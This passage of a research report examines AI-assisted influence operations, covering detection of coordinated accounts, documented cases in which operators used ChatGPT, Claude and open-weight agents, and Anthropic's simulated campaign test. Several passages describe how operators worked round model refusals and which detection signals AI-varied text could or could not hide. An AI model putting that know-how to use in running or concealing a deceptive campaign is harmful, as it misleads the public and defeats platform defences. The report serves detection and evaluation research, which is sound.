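Category Two is the fairest rating for most of Spamouflage and for the Takaichi campaign. The higher categories are hard to apply. News coverage of a campaign's failure hardly counts as a breakout. If a death threat counts as a call for violence, a single post that almost nobody saw could put the whole network in Category Six. Evaluators who borrow the scale should rate each burst of activity on its own and record violent content separately.

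Nimmo devised the scale and helped write the Graphika and Meta reports, so these sources are not fully independent. But Google's separate data support the same low rating.

A more basic problem is that much of this work was never meant to spread, so the objection in *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* applies to it. Harassment, for example, needs only one reader. Researchers at Clemson University found more than 12,000 tweets attacking the New Yorker journalist Jiayang Fan under one hashtag. Jiajun Qiu, a Chinese academic now living in Virginia, received messages that threatened him with arrest and named his church. He told CNN he lives in fear every day.

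Other posts are meant to make genuine ones harder to find. Before the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, human rights groups used the hashtag #GenocideGames to draw attention to China's treatment of the Uyghurs. Accounts that Darren Linvill and his colleagues at Clemson attribute to Spamouflage then filled the hashtag with irrelevant tweets. Linvill argues that this "flooding" reduced views of the genuine messages. The irrelevant tweets could do this without getting any likes, so low engagement doesn't show that they failed.

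The campaigns also target dissidents' accounts. The ChatGPT user claimed that operators had filed thousands of false reports against a dissident named Hui Bo and created dozens of accounts in his name. In late November 2025, OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that a search for his name returned impostors. OpenAI could not confirm that the false reports had caused the restriction, and Hui was still posting under the same account.

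Researchers could measure some of these effects directly on a simulated platform. They could record what share of the posts users see under a hashtag is genuine, before and after an agent floods it, or check whether a search for a person's name still finds the real account. They could not measure fear this way, so they would have to interview people whom real campaigns have targeted and compare how much those people speak in public before and after the harassment begins.

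## How coordinated accounts were detected on Twitter

A reader could guess that a Spamouflage comment with a serial number attached came from a list, but most fake accounts look ordinary when read one at a time. Researchers therefore compare accounts and look for groups that behave more alike than independent people would. They developed many of these methods on Twitter, now X, because the company published the posts of accounts it had removed. Twitter's *Disclosing state-linked information operations we've removed* calls this archive the only one of its kind in the industry.

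### The archive and its gaps

The first release, in October 2018, combined the Internet Research Agency accounts described earlier with 770 accounts that may have been based in Iran. It contained 10 million tweets and more than 2 million images, videos and other media, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter shares millions of tweets linked to Russia and Iran* (2018). By early 2022 the public archive had grown to 37 datasets and more than 200 million posts, X reports.

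Before the archive, researchers could show that a cluster of accounts looked suspicious, but they usually had no independent way to check. With the archive, they could hide the labels, run a detector, and count how many of the removed accounts the detector found.

Twitter's archive covers only campaigns that Twitter caught, so a detector that finds 90% of the archived accounts might find far fewer of the ones that escaped. Testing detectors on the archive may also be circular. Twitter has never published its exact methods, and if it caught many accounts by looking for copied posts, any detector that does the same will seem better than it is. The archive also leaves out posts that had been deleted, so a campaign that deleted its own posts looks less active than it was.

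The archive is also getting old, so the public evidence on accuracy comes from campaigns that ran before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 Twitter stopped releasing data publicly and began sharing it with a group of approved researchers. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* (DiResta) describes a release to this group on October 26, 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law* (Dang, 2023) reports that nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who worked on the program then left, while at least a dozen more datasets were in preparation. In 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, but it disclosed few details.

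A good detector must also avoid flagging genuine users, and the archive contains no group of genuine users to test this on. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, built comparison groups for 26 campaigns. For each campaign, they found other accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates, and collected up to 100 of each account's posts from those dates. This produced about 303,000 "control" accounts and 13 million posts. Matching by topic makes the test fairer than picking users at random, because random users may be easy to tell apart by language or topic alone.

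Some control accounts are probably spammers, so correctly flagging a spam network counts as a false positive. The archive also holds each campaign account's full history, often many years of posts, while each control account has only a few days of posts.

### Building a similarity network

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out a general method that much later work follows. They assume that genuine users act somewhat independently, so surprisingly similar behavior is evidence of coordination. They then build a similarity network, a graph that links accounts whose behavior is more alike than chance would explain.

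The researcher first guesses what a campaign's accounts would repeat, such as links, hashtags, retweets (reposts of other people's tweets), images or posting times. The researcher then drops accounts with too little activity to compare, and counts how many times each remaining account used each item.

Raw counts are misleading because popular items connect almost everyone. Two users who both retweet a pop star have little in common, but two who both share an obscure article from a new website might. Researchers therefore give more weight to rare items. One common formula, which Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use, gives item *j* the weight

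w(j) = ln(1 + N / n(j))

where N is the number of accounts in the data and n(j) is the number that used the item. Multiplying the count by the weight gives account *a* a score for each item:

x(a, j) = count(a, j) × w(j)

The full list of an account's scores is its profile. The similarity of accounts *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their profiles:

s(a, b) = Σ x(a, j) · x(b, j) / [ √Σ x(a, j)² × √Σ x(b, j)² ]

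The sums run over all items. The result is 0 if the accounts have no items in common and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions, even if one posts ten times as much.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 accounts, of which 500 used the hashtag #election. Only four accounts shared link P, and a different four shared link Q. The weight of the hashtag is ln(1 + 1,000/500), or about 1.1, and the weight of each link is ln(1 + 1,000/4), or about 5.5. Three of the accounts behaved as follows:

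| Account | Uses of #election | Shares of link P | Shares of link Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The weights change which pair looks suspicious:

| Pair | Similarity from raw counts | Similarity after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| A and C | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| B and C | 0.43 | 0.06 |

A looks most like C on raw counts, because both used the popular hashtag four times, but most like B after weighting, because both shared the obscure link. A researcher who kept only ties above 0.9 would link A to B and leave C unlinked. In real data, researchers would usually drop an account with this little activity at the start.

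In the last step, Pacheco and colleagues keep only the strongest ties and treat any set of accounts that remains connected as a suspected group. They applied this to retweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organization that Russian disinformation had targeted. Among 11,669 accounts, they kept the top 0.5% of ties and found two main groups, one that attacked the White Helmets and one that supported them.

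Coordination is not always deceptive. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 US midterm elections had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump. The app tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. A similarity network can show that accounts act together, but a person still has to work out who is behind them and whether those people are hiding their involvement.

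### How accurate the networks were

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach against Twitter's labels, using 49 million tweets from campaigns in six countries or pairs of countries. It built five networks, based on shared links, shared retweets, identical hashtag sequences, rapid retweets of the same user, and similar text.

The main measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random control. Random guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that kept the strongest ties between accounts scored between 0.47 and 0.61 with the strict cutoffs from earlier research, and between 0.52 and 0.72 with better cutoffs. The scores are low partly because earlier researchers chose strict cutoffs to avoid accusing innocent people and accepted that they would miss many fake accounts.

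Luceri and colleagues got better results by looking at an account's position in the whole network. They used eigenvector centrality, which gives an account a high score if it has ties to many accounts that themselves score highly:

c(a) = (1/λ) × Σ c(b)

The sum runs over all accounts *b* with a tie to *a*, and λ is a constant for the network. An account that is moderately similar to fifty campaign members can rank above one with a single very close match, who may just be a friend. Ranking accounts this way found about as many campaign accounts as keeping the strongest ties, and it raised precision (the share of flagged accounts that really belonged to a campaign) by 0.42 on average.

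No single type of behavior was enough to detect every campaign. The table shows the share of campaign accounts that appeared in each network. An account missing from a network cannot be found with it.

| Campaigns | Most complete single network | Least complete single network | All five combined | AUC of the combined network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | Retweets, 94% | Links, 44% | 97% | 0.97 |
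| Russia | Links, 94% | Rapid retweets, 34% | 97% | 0.89 |
| Venezuela | Links, 91% | Hashtag sequences, 38% | 96% | 0.88 |
| China | Links, 77% | Rapid retweets, 12% | 84% | 0.82 |
| Iran | Similar text, 64% | Rapid retweets, 22% | 87% | 0.77 |
| Egypt and UAE | Links, 89% | Rapid retweets, 11% | 96% | 0.70 |

Combining the networks mainly protects against choosing the wrong one, and it does not always give the best result. For Egypt and the UAE, hashtag sequences alone scored 0.84.

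Luceri and colleagues also trained a classifier on known campaign accounts and their positions in the combined network. It reached an AUC of about 0.94 and a precision of 0.96. However, it was trained on some of a campaign's accounts and tested on others from the same campaign, and a defender facing a new campaign has no known accounts to train on.

Another reason for caution is that some of the accuracy may come from distinguishing busy accounts from quiet ones. In the Chinese data, the average campaign account had about 2,700 tweets and the average control had 46, because of the way the controls were collected. Busy accounts have more chances to share something with another account.

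### Similarity by chance

Silva and colleagues measured how similar accounts can look by chance. They shuffled which accounts used which items, while keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity roughly fixed. This removed any coordination, so the remaining similarity was due to chance. In the shuffled Cuban data, two accounts that had each used ten hashtags typically had a similarity of about 0.2, while two that had each used 500 had a similarity above 0.9. A similarity of about 0.74 was therefore very unusual for one real pair, while another pair with almost the same similarity was less alike than chance would predict.

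The method then ranked accounts by how surprising their similarities were, given their activity. Across nine campaigns, its best version had an average AUC of about 0.75. It was almost perfect for one Venezuelan campaign but scored only 0.34 for one Iranian campaign, which means it usually ranked genuine accounts as more suspicious than the campaign's. These scores exclude accounts with too little activity to judge, including about half of the 9,800 campaign accounts. A campaign whose accounts rarely post could mostly escape this kind of analysis.

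A tight cluster of accounts does not prove a campaign either. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) searched 26 campaigns for groups of accounts that acted on the same items at nearly the same time. They almost always found a group that was significantly denser than chance, even when the group was not the campaign. Genuine users also react to breaking news at the same time. Conclusions varied with the assumptions made about normal timing. A related paper, *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025), reassessed claims that governments had coordinated their campaigns with one another. According to Iannucci and colleagues, the statistical evidence for that coordination disappeared once the analysis included genuine accounts.

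Iannucci and colleagues also ask how strong a signal has to be before anyone could detect it. For a group of *k* coordinated accounts among *n*, they show that an exhaustive search succeeds in very large networks when the average signal per pair exceeds

2 × √[ ln(n/k) / (k − 1) ]

in units of the normal variation between pairs. As a rough illustration, a group of 100 among 10,000 accounts needs a signal of about 0.43, and a group of 10 needs about 1.75. The small group has to coordinate four times as visibly before it can be found. Combining several independent types of behavior helps. Four equally strong ones would halve the required signal.

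If a detector misses an AI's accounts, an evaluator will find the result hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts there were. The detector might miss ten accounts run by a mediocre model but catch a hundred run by a better one.

### The same habits in many countries

In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) linked two accounts if both posted the same message within one minute of each other, or if both retweeted the same message within one minute of each other on at least ten occasions. They counted any account with at least one link as detected.

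Across the campaigns with more than 50,000 tweets, this rule detected 74% of the accounts on average. For the Internet Research Agency's American campaign, it detected more than 80% while wrongly flagging about 1% of genuine users. The comparison was fairer than most because the researchers matched each campaign account with a genuine user from the target country who tweeted about as often. In a second comparison, the genuine users had also joined the same debates. When the researchers tried the rule on a grassroots campaign in which Germans encouraged one another to get vaccinated against COVID-19, its members looked like ordinary users.

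The 1% figure may not hold on a whole platform, though. The rule flags an account if it matches any other account in the data, so more accounts mean more chances for a coincidental match. If 1% of users in a sample of 1,000 match another user by chance, and every pair is equally likely to match, then almost 10% would do so in a sample of 10,000.

Schoch and colleagues explain the shared pattern with principal–agent theory, which deals with hiring people whose work is hard to monitor. The organizer of a campaign wants convincing personas, but the paid workers want to get their work done with little effort, and they know much better than the organizer how hard they have tried. So they copy text from one account to another, and they tend to work office hours. Campaign accounts in many countries were most active during the working day and less active on local days off, while genuine users were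 more active in the evening.

This fits what is known about the Internet Research Agency, where managers set quotas and reviewed posts but most accounts still left traces. Posting data cannot show why two accounts published the same sentence. A lazy worker might have copied it, or a manager might have told everyone to post it. The difference matters for AI because a model does not need to copy posts to save effort, but it could still receive the same instruction for every account.

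Schoch and colleagues addressed the risk of circularity by including a campaign by South Korea's secret service, whose account names came from agents' laptops and not from Twitter. This is a useful check, but it covers only one campaign, and that campaign had also been caught.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Fake accounts are usually a small minority, which makes even a good detector unreliable. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are fake. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine accounts (its false positive rate).

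- It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 fake accounts.
- It wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine accounts.
- In total it flags 10,890 accounts, and 900 of these, or about 8%, are fake.

If the platform suspended every flagged account, it would suspend about 11 genuine users for each fake one. For half of the flagged accounts to be fake, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

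Tests usually hide this problem because they contain far too high a share of fake accounts. On a test set with 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine accounts, the same detector would be right 99% of the time. Silva and colleagues scored data that was split almost evenly. Luceri and colleagues had about 16 controls for each campaign account, which is better but still far from realistic. When they pooled all the countries, their classifier had a precision of 0.95 and found 70% of the campaign accounts. If those figures apply to the full mix of accounts, the false positive rate was about 0.2%. On the platform with a million accounts, roughly a quarter of the accounts it flagged would be fake.

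Requiring two kinds of evidence can greatly reduce false positives. If two detectors each had the rates in the example and made their errors independently, both would flag 810 of the fake accounts and only about 100 of the genuine ones, so 89% of the accounts flagged by both would be fake. In practice their errors overlap, since a very active user is more likely to set off both. Investigators can also review a suspected group as a whole, which takes much less work than checking thousands of accounts one by one.

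An evaluator who reports that a detector caught a model's accounts should therefore also report the false positive rate and estimate how many genuine accounts the detector would wrongly flag on a platform of realistic size. Otherwise a defense may look strong even though it produces too many false positives for any platform to use.

### What varied AI text could hide

Human operators often reused text because writing new versions took time. A language model can write a different version for every account. How much this would help a campaign depends on what makes its accounts similar.

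| Source of the similarity | Examples | What varied text could change in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | The same message from two accounts within a minute; near-identical wording | A lot for exact copies, less for methods that compare meaning |
| Shared timing and targets | The same links, hashtags and retweets; rapid retweets of the same user | Very little, because the accounts still promote the same things |
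| Central control | Shared working hours; accounts that start and stop together; account names passed between users | Nothing directly, although a campaign run by software need not keep office hours |

In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues suggested that an operator could use GPT-2, an early language model, to paraphrase its messages. They designed their hashtag test because they expected the paraphrased posts to keep the same hashtags, which a campaign uses to reach its audience.

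The Twitter data suggest that much coordination would remain visible even without copied messages. In the data from Luceri and colleagues, between 58% and 94% of each country's campaign accounts appeared in the retweet network, which does not use what the accounts wrote themselves. A detector could analyze these accounts' retweets, though it would not necessarily catch them all. The 74% that Schoch and colleagues report combines copied messages with shared retweets, so it does not show how many accounts they would have found from retweets alone. AI agents may also produce shared retweet patterns. In a simulation described in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), agents with a common goal began to amplify the same posts without instructions on how to coordinate. Platforms can also check logins and devices, which outside researchers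 cannot see.

Campaigns often aim to make a link, post or hashtag look popular, so their accounts can't easily avoid promoting the same targets. A campaign that works through private conversations doesn't need shared targets. Its accounts could each befriend different people and share almost nothing in public, which would leave a similarity network with very little to compare.

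## Campaigns caught using AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, investigators have repeatedly caught people using language models to run influence campaigns. The investigators' reports show which tasks the operators gave to a model, which they did themselves, and what audience they reached.

An early case was fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described in 2023. ChatGPT wrote posts and replies for the accounts, which seem to have existed to promote cryptocurrency websites. The researchers found the accounts by searching for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing requests. The accounts had posted it by mistake. An operator who filtered out such phrases would have escaped this search.

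### From writing comments to deciding when to post

The first political influence campaigns caught using AI used it mainly to save labor. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to covert campaigns, and that its services had not significantly increased the campaigns' audiences. In Michigan Public (2024), Ben Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, said all of these operators mixed AI text with human writing. He said AI helped with volume and translation but not with the main problem of distribution, which is getting material in front of people in a way that seems credible.

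OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes a campaign that the company disrupted in June 2024. The operators used OpenAI's models to write biographies for personas, analyze other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies in many languages. The comments often praised the government of Azerbaijan, but the range of topics suggested a commercial service with several clients. OpenAI identified about 150 accounts on X and Facebook and judged that a campaign of this size would once have needed a large team.

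The most popular account that OpenAI found on X had 222 followers, and most had about 20. Real people sometimes replied, though only to disagree. When OpenAI banned the operators, the accounts stopped posting for many weeks. Some resumed in late August, and a few of their new posts appeared to come from another company's model.

The same people seem to have returned with a more ambitious system. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links A2Z to the influence-for-hire service that Anthropic exposed in April 2025. That service ran over 100 personas on Facebook and X for clients in at least four campaigns, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025). Claude wrote prompts for image generators and replies in each persona's voice and language. Its new role was deciding when each account would comment on, like or share a real user's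 post.

The operators built the system around the personas, each with a set of political views. They kept structured records of each persona's traits, past interactions and favorite themes so that Claude could keep the persona consistent across platforms. The clients' aims included promoting the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and supporting political figures in Kenya. Anthropic found that the operators valued long-lasting accounts over viral posts.

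The two campaigns are useful to compare because they probably had the same operator and were similar in size. From the first to the second, the model took over decisions that people would once have made hundreds of times a day. It is much less clear whether this won a larger audience. Anthropic reported that the personas engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts, but that is the number of accounts the personas approached, whether or not they replied.

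### Nine campaigns that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The last column of the table gives Anthropic's own ratings on the Breakout Scale.

| Campaign | Work given to Claude | Work people kept | Size | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts, scoring of employees | Topics, talking points, broadcasting | A radio station and several Telegram channels | Four |
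| French advertising agency targeting audiences on six continents | Writing articles and slanting real ones | Building the sites, setting the slant | About 70 news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | Two |
| Turkish technology company targeting Malaysia | Software for targeting voters and running accounts; false dossiers | Choosing whom to promote or attack | About 1,000 X accounts and a news site | Two |
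| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, translations, captions for live television | Choosing sources, editing, publishing | Official outlets and allied channels | None given |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Plans, manuals, personas, posts in six languages | Setting aims, running a network of activists | Over 100 channels on Iranian platforms | Three |
| Supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League | Headlines, false stories, image prompts | Choosing themes, writing the software | One operator with 29 Claude accounts | Three |
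| Iranian opposition group | Impersonating an activist, profiling contacts, writing posts | Review by editors and a committee | At least four operators, with their own broadcast channels | Two |
| Political marketer in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | Topics, talking points, hashtags | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| Campaign linked to UAE officials | Reports, testimony, profiles of politicians | Strategy, funding | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |

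People chose the political aim in every case, and in most they also supplied the talking points. The Bangladeshi campaign came closest to running by itself. Its operator wrote a program that had Claude write 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts per run. Other software turned the results into videos and scheduled them on YouTube. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, the output of about 100 runs. The campaign shows that one person can automate production. Because the program followed fixed steps, it is weak evidence that a model can detect that a campaign is failing and adjust it.

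The Iranian opposition group gave its agent more freedom. Several operators shared an agent with files of long-term instructions, which let it keep producing material without a person directing each session. They also had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The campaign still rates only Category Two, which illustrates the scale's weakness with campaigns that work through relationships.

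The campaigns that reached the most people already had somewhere to publish. The Central African operator broadcast scripts on a radio station that outside researchers say Russia's Wagner Group created in 2017. Russian state media had viewers and readers long before their staff used Claude. In these cases, Claude sped up editorial work. The radio operation's Category Four rating therefore mostly reflects the station's reach, and would probably have been the same if people had written the scripts.

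By contrast, the French agency started without an audience. Its network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable response. The agency had Claude adapt articles to different regions and political views, but in September 2025 its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. This fits the evidence from Twitter that rewriting text does not hide shared timing.

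In Malaysia, the operators' dashboard reported that the campaign had generated millions of views for a senior official. Anthropic could not verify those figures, and the dashboard also let users set how many artificial views a target should receive. One user requested a million for the prime minister. An evaluator who takes view counts from an agent's own tools could be measuring the number of views the agent was told to produce.

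Anthropic's ratings also need careful interpretation. The Bangladeshi campaign is in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts' usual audiences. The Kenyan campaign is in Category One because it stayed on one platform. The difference may reflect where the operators posted more than how people responded. In the UAE case, Anthropic's overview describes ghost-written testimony as delivered at a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but the detailed account adds that Anthropic could not confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience. Proof that the testimony had influenced the council would justify a rating higher than Three.

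Anthropic argues that Claude let the Iranian institutions produce plans and manuals that would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. This is a plausible estimate of the labor saved, but it does not measure uplift, because nobody knows what the institutions would have produced with another tool. It is also unclear how much the documents helped, since manuals can go unused and a better-organized plan does not necessarily reach more people.

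Refusals slowed some operators but did not stop them. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The operators in Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording for the same project. These exchanges are evidence about the propensity of the models involved, which were versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. None of the influence cases involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models, so these cases provide little evidence about what the strongest models could do for an operator.

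### ChatGPT in Chinese, Russian and Iranian campaigns

The two Chinese cases in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) were closer to ordinary comment writing. In the first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", people who were probably employees of a private company working for provincial governments posed as Americans worried about electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to write short comments, make images and comic strips, and edit their work reports. They also asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Fake accounts then posted the material on X with links to real news stories about power prices.

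The work reports show that staff planned more than comments. One discussed how to build trustworthy personas on Facebook, test different topics and formats, and combine ordinary posts with advertisements. But a report to a manager or client describes what staff intend to do, and OpenAI found no evidence that this campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

In the second case, "Tech and Tariffs", the operators asked for large batches of comments and for cartoons about American trade policy, specifying that the cartoons show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI rated this campaign Category One, and most of the posts it identified got little or no visible response. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data, but their text did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected the two groups because they repeatedly reposted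 and interacted with one another. OpenAI was a target of this campaign and so had a reason to present it as serious, but it was open about the poor results.

Even when AI text leads investigators to a campaign, the model may have written only part of it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed the people promoting the "International Burke Institute", the invented think tank whose Facebook Pages had about 200 followers. ChatGPT wrote promotional posts, but OpenAI's models did not generate the institute's website, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. Some of the site's articles were years old or credited to the wrong authors, and others looked like machine translations. Meta found the related network on its platforms after OpenAI shared information about the case.

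Two campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 reached further, largely because outsiders helped spread their messages. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes both. In the Russian campaign, "Dark Clark", operators used a fabricated identity to run the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians and who seem to have written much of the center's published research.

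The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of the work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. At least some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. That is a better result than most of the campaigns above achieved, but it is hard to credit the model for it. A human forger could have written the documents, and people still had to build the center, recruit its staff and spread the claims.

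The Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", relied on editors to publish its articles. Its operators used the names of seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran in about a dozen outlets, counting republished pieces. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write pitches to editors, and write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, though it is unknown how many of them read the articles.

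The bylines lasted unusually long, from July 2025 to October 2026. Editors who accepted the articles gave the operators an audience and some credibility that they would otherwise have had to build themselves. PeaceData had done the reverse, using real freelancers at a fake outlet. OpenAI said that both October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

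### Agents built on open-weight models

The campaigns above left records with the companies whose models they used, but an operator who downloads an open-weight model leaves no such record. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 New York Times report that groups had used Chinese open-weight models to build agents that ran thousands of fake accounts. US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

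Hundreds of agents reportedly opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted false information about politics and current events. US officials described the campaigns as among the first in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. If that is right, the agents did much more than the models in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases. People still built and launched the agents, and presumably chose their aims.

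IntelEye, one of the Israeli firms, ran about 1,000 accounts using agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election. The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, denied that it runs influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse such models. Posting on both sides is consistent with that explanation, but a firm might also do it to test a product or inflame an argument.

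Sellek's own account suggests that the project achieved less than "every stage". IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts instead of having its agents create them, and only about 1,000 worked. The agents then commented on posts to raise engagement, but Sellek said they were not very successful. An evaluation that credited the agents with all 10,000 accounts would overstate the size of the working network about tenfold. An evaluation would also need to record who obtained the accounts, because buying them avoids one of the harder parts of the task.

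A month before the Times investigation, Meta said in a report that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale, but it had found some form of generative AI in every influence network the report disclosed. In one for-hire network based in Israel, people set up Facebook Pages and Instagram accounts posing as local news outlets, religious organizations and activists in several countries. Automated accounts then made these look popular by posting comments, using an AI service to write comments that fitted each post.

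Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts, 215 Facebook accounts and 4 Pages belonging to this network. About 248,000 accounts followed its Instagram accounts, more than followed the French and Spanish network on Facebook. The operators spent only about $100 on advertising. This is one of the better results for a campaign that automated its engagement, though some of the followers may have been fake, since the network existed partly to inflate such numbers.

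Broader data from X suggest that AI agents had not yet transformed influence campaigns. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the contractor Two Six Technologies, tracked inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts from 2024 to 2026. Each country consistently had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts, while the volume of posts fell by half. Operators were reusing old accounts for new campaigns. The company suggests that operators may have lacked the skill to create accounts with agents, or that X's defenses may have stopped them.

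These figures count against the prediction that easily produced text would lead to a flood of posts. They are less informative about skilled agents. In testing, the method found an average of 83% of the relevant accounts (its recall), but it covered only persistent accounts that openly favored Russia or China. VPN Central's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* notes that it did not cover accounts used once and discarded, or "deep-cover" accounts that avoid direct references to Russia, China or Ukraine. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University told the Times that agents can blend in and look more like human users. Such a count is less likely to include the agents that do this best.

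### What investigators may be missing

Reported impact is usually low, perhaps partly because of how investigators find campaigns. An AI developer can read an operator's prompts, often before any material reaches the public. Anthropic acknowledges that it relies on public posts and information from others to follow a campaign once it is live. It also banned some operators before they could build an audience, so those cases provide little evidence of how far the material might have spread.

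Many of the operators were also careless. The Iranian officials used foreign phone numbers to hide their location but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. The Bangladeshi operator named a program "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Operators who reveal this much to an American company's chatbot are probably easier to catch, so the known cases may understate what a careful operator could achieve.

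Selective publication can also make AI campaigns look more impressive than they usually are. Anthropic published the most notable and novel cases it had found, not a sample of typical misuse, and the unpublished cases may well be less ambitious. The published cases can therefore show that operators have used a model for a particular job, but not how often they do so or how often they succeed.

In other fields, researchers estimate how much they have missed by comparing two independent searches. If one search finds n₁ campaigns, another finds n₂, and m campaigns appear in both, the estimated total is

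N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose two developers find 20 and 15 campaigns, with 5 in common. The estimated total is 60, and they have found 30 of them. The method fails if one developer's search influences the other's, which can happen when developers share tips. For example, Anthropic investigated the Kenyan campaign after OpenAI warned it about related activity. If tips raised the overlap from 5 to 10, the estimate would fall to 30 even though the true number of campaigns had not changed. The estimate would also leave out campaigns that use only open-weight models, because neither developer's search would find them.

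Some campaigns last a long time before anyone exposes them. In October 2025 the research group Citizen Lab described PRISONBREAK, a network of more than 50 X profiles that used AI to encourage Iranians to revolt. Schneier on Security's *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025) reproduces the main findings. The operators, probably Israeli, created the network in 2023 but were mostly inactive until January 2025, about nine months before Citizen Lab exposed it. Nine months is only a minimum for how long such a network can survive, because longer campaigns may still be running.

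Specialists disagree about what to conclude from this record. In October 2026, DiResta still treated the influence of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, is more confident about reach, judging that AI almost certainly expanded that of Iran's information campaigns during recent crises. That is possible, but a war draws attention to whatever its parties publish, so AI's contribution is hard to isolate. DiResta's position fits the documented cases better, since the campaigns with the largest audiences mostly relied on people who already followed broadcasters, editors or existing networks.

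The most effective campaigns may still be ones that nobody has found, and no number of failed campaigns can rule this out. It is more plausible for campaigns run through private conversations, which have few witnesses, than for campaigns that reach millions of people, including journalists, researchers and political opponents who may investigate. The contacts of the impersonated Iranian activist apparently noticed nothing, and Anthropic could see the operation because its operators used Claude. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, they could have held the same conversations without any AI developer being able to see them.

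## Anthropic's simulated campaign test

People did much of the work in even the most automated of the nine Claude campaigns, so those campaigns do not show what a model would do if an operator gave it the whole job. Anthropic studies this by having its models run campaigns on simulated social media. The test first appeared in April, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests.

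### How a run works

The evaluators connect a helpful-only variant of the model to a harness with several simulated platforms and tools for creating or acquiring accounts, posting, and tracking how the posts perform. They then assign the model a campaign meant to last several weeks.

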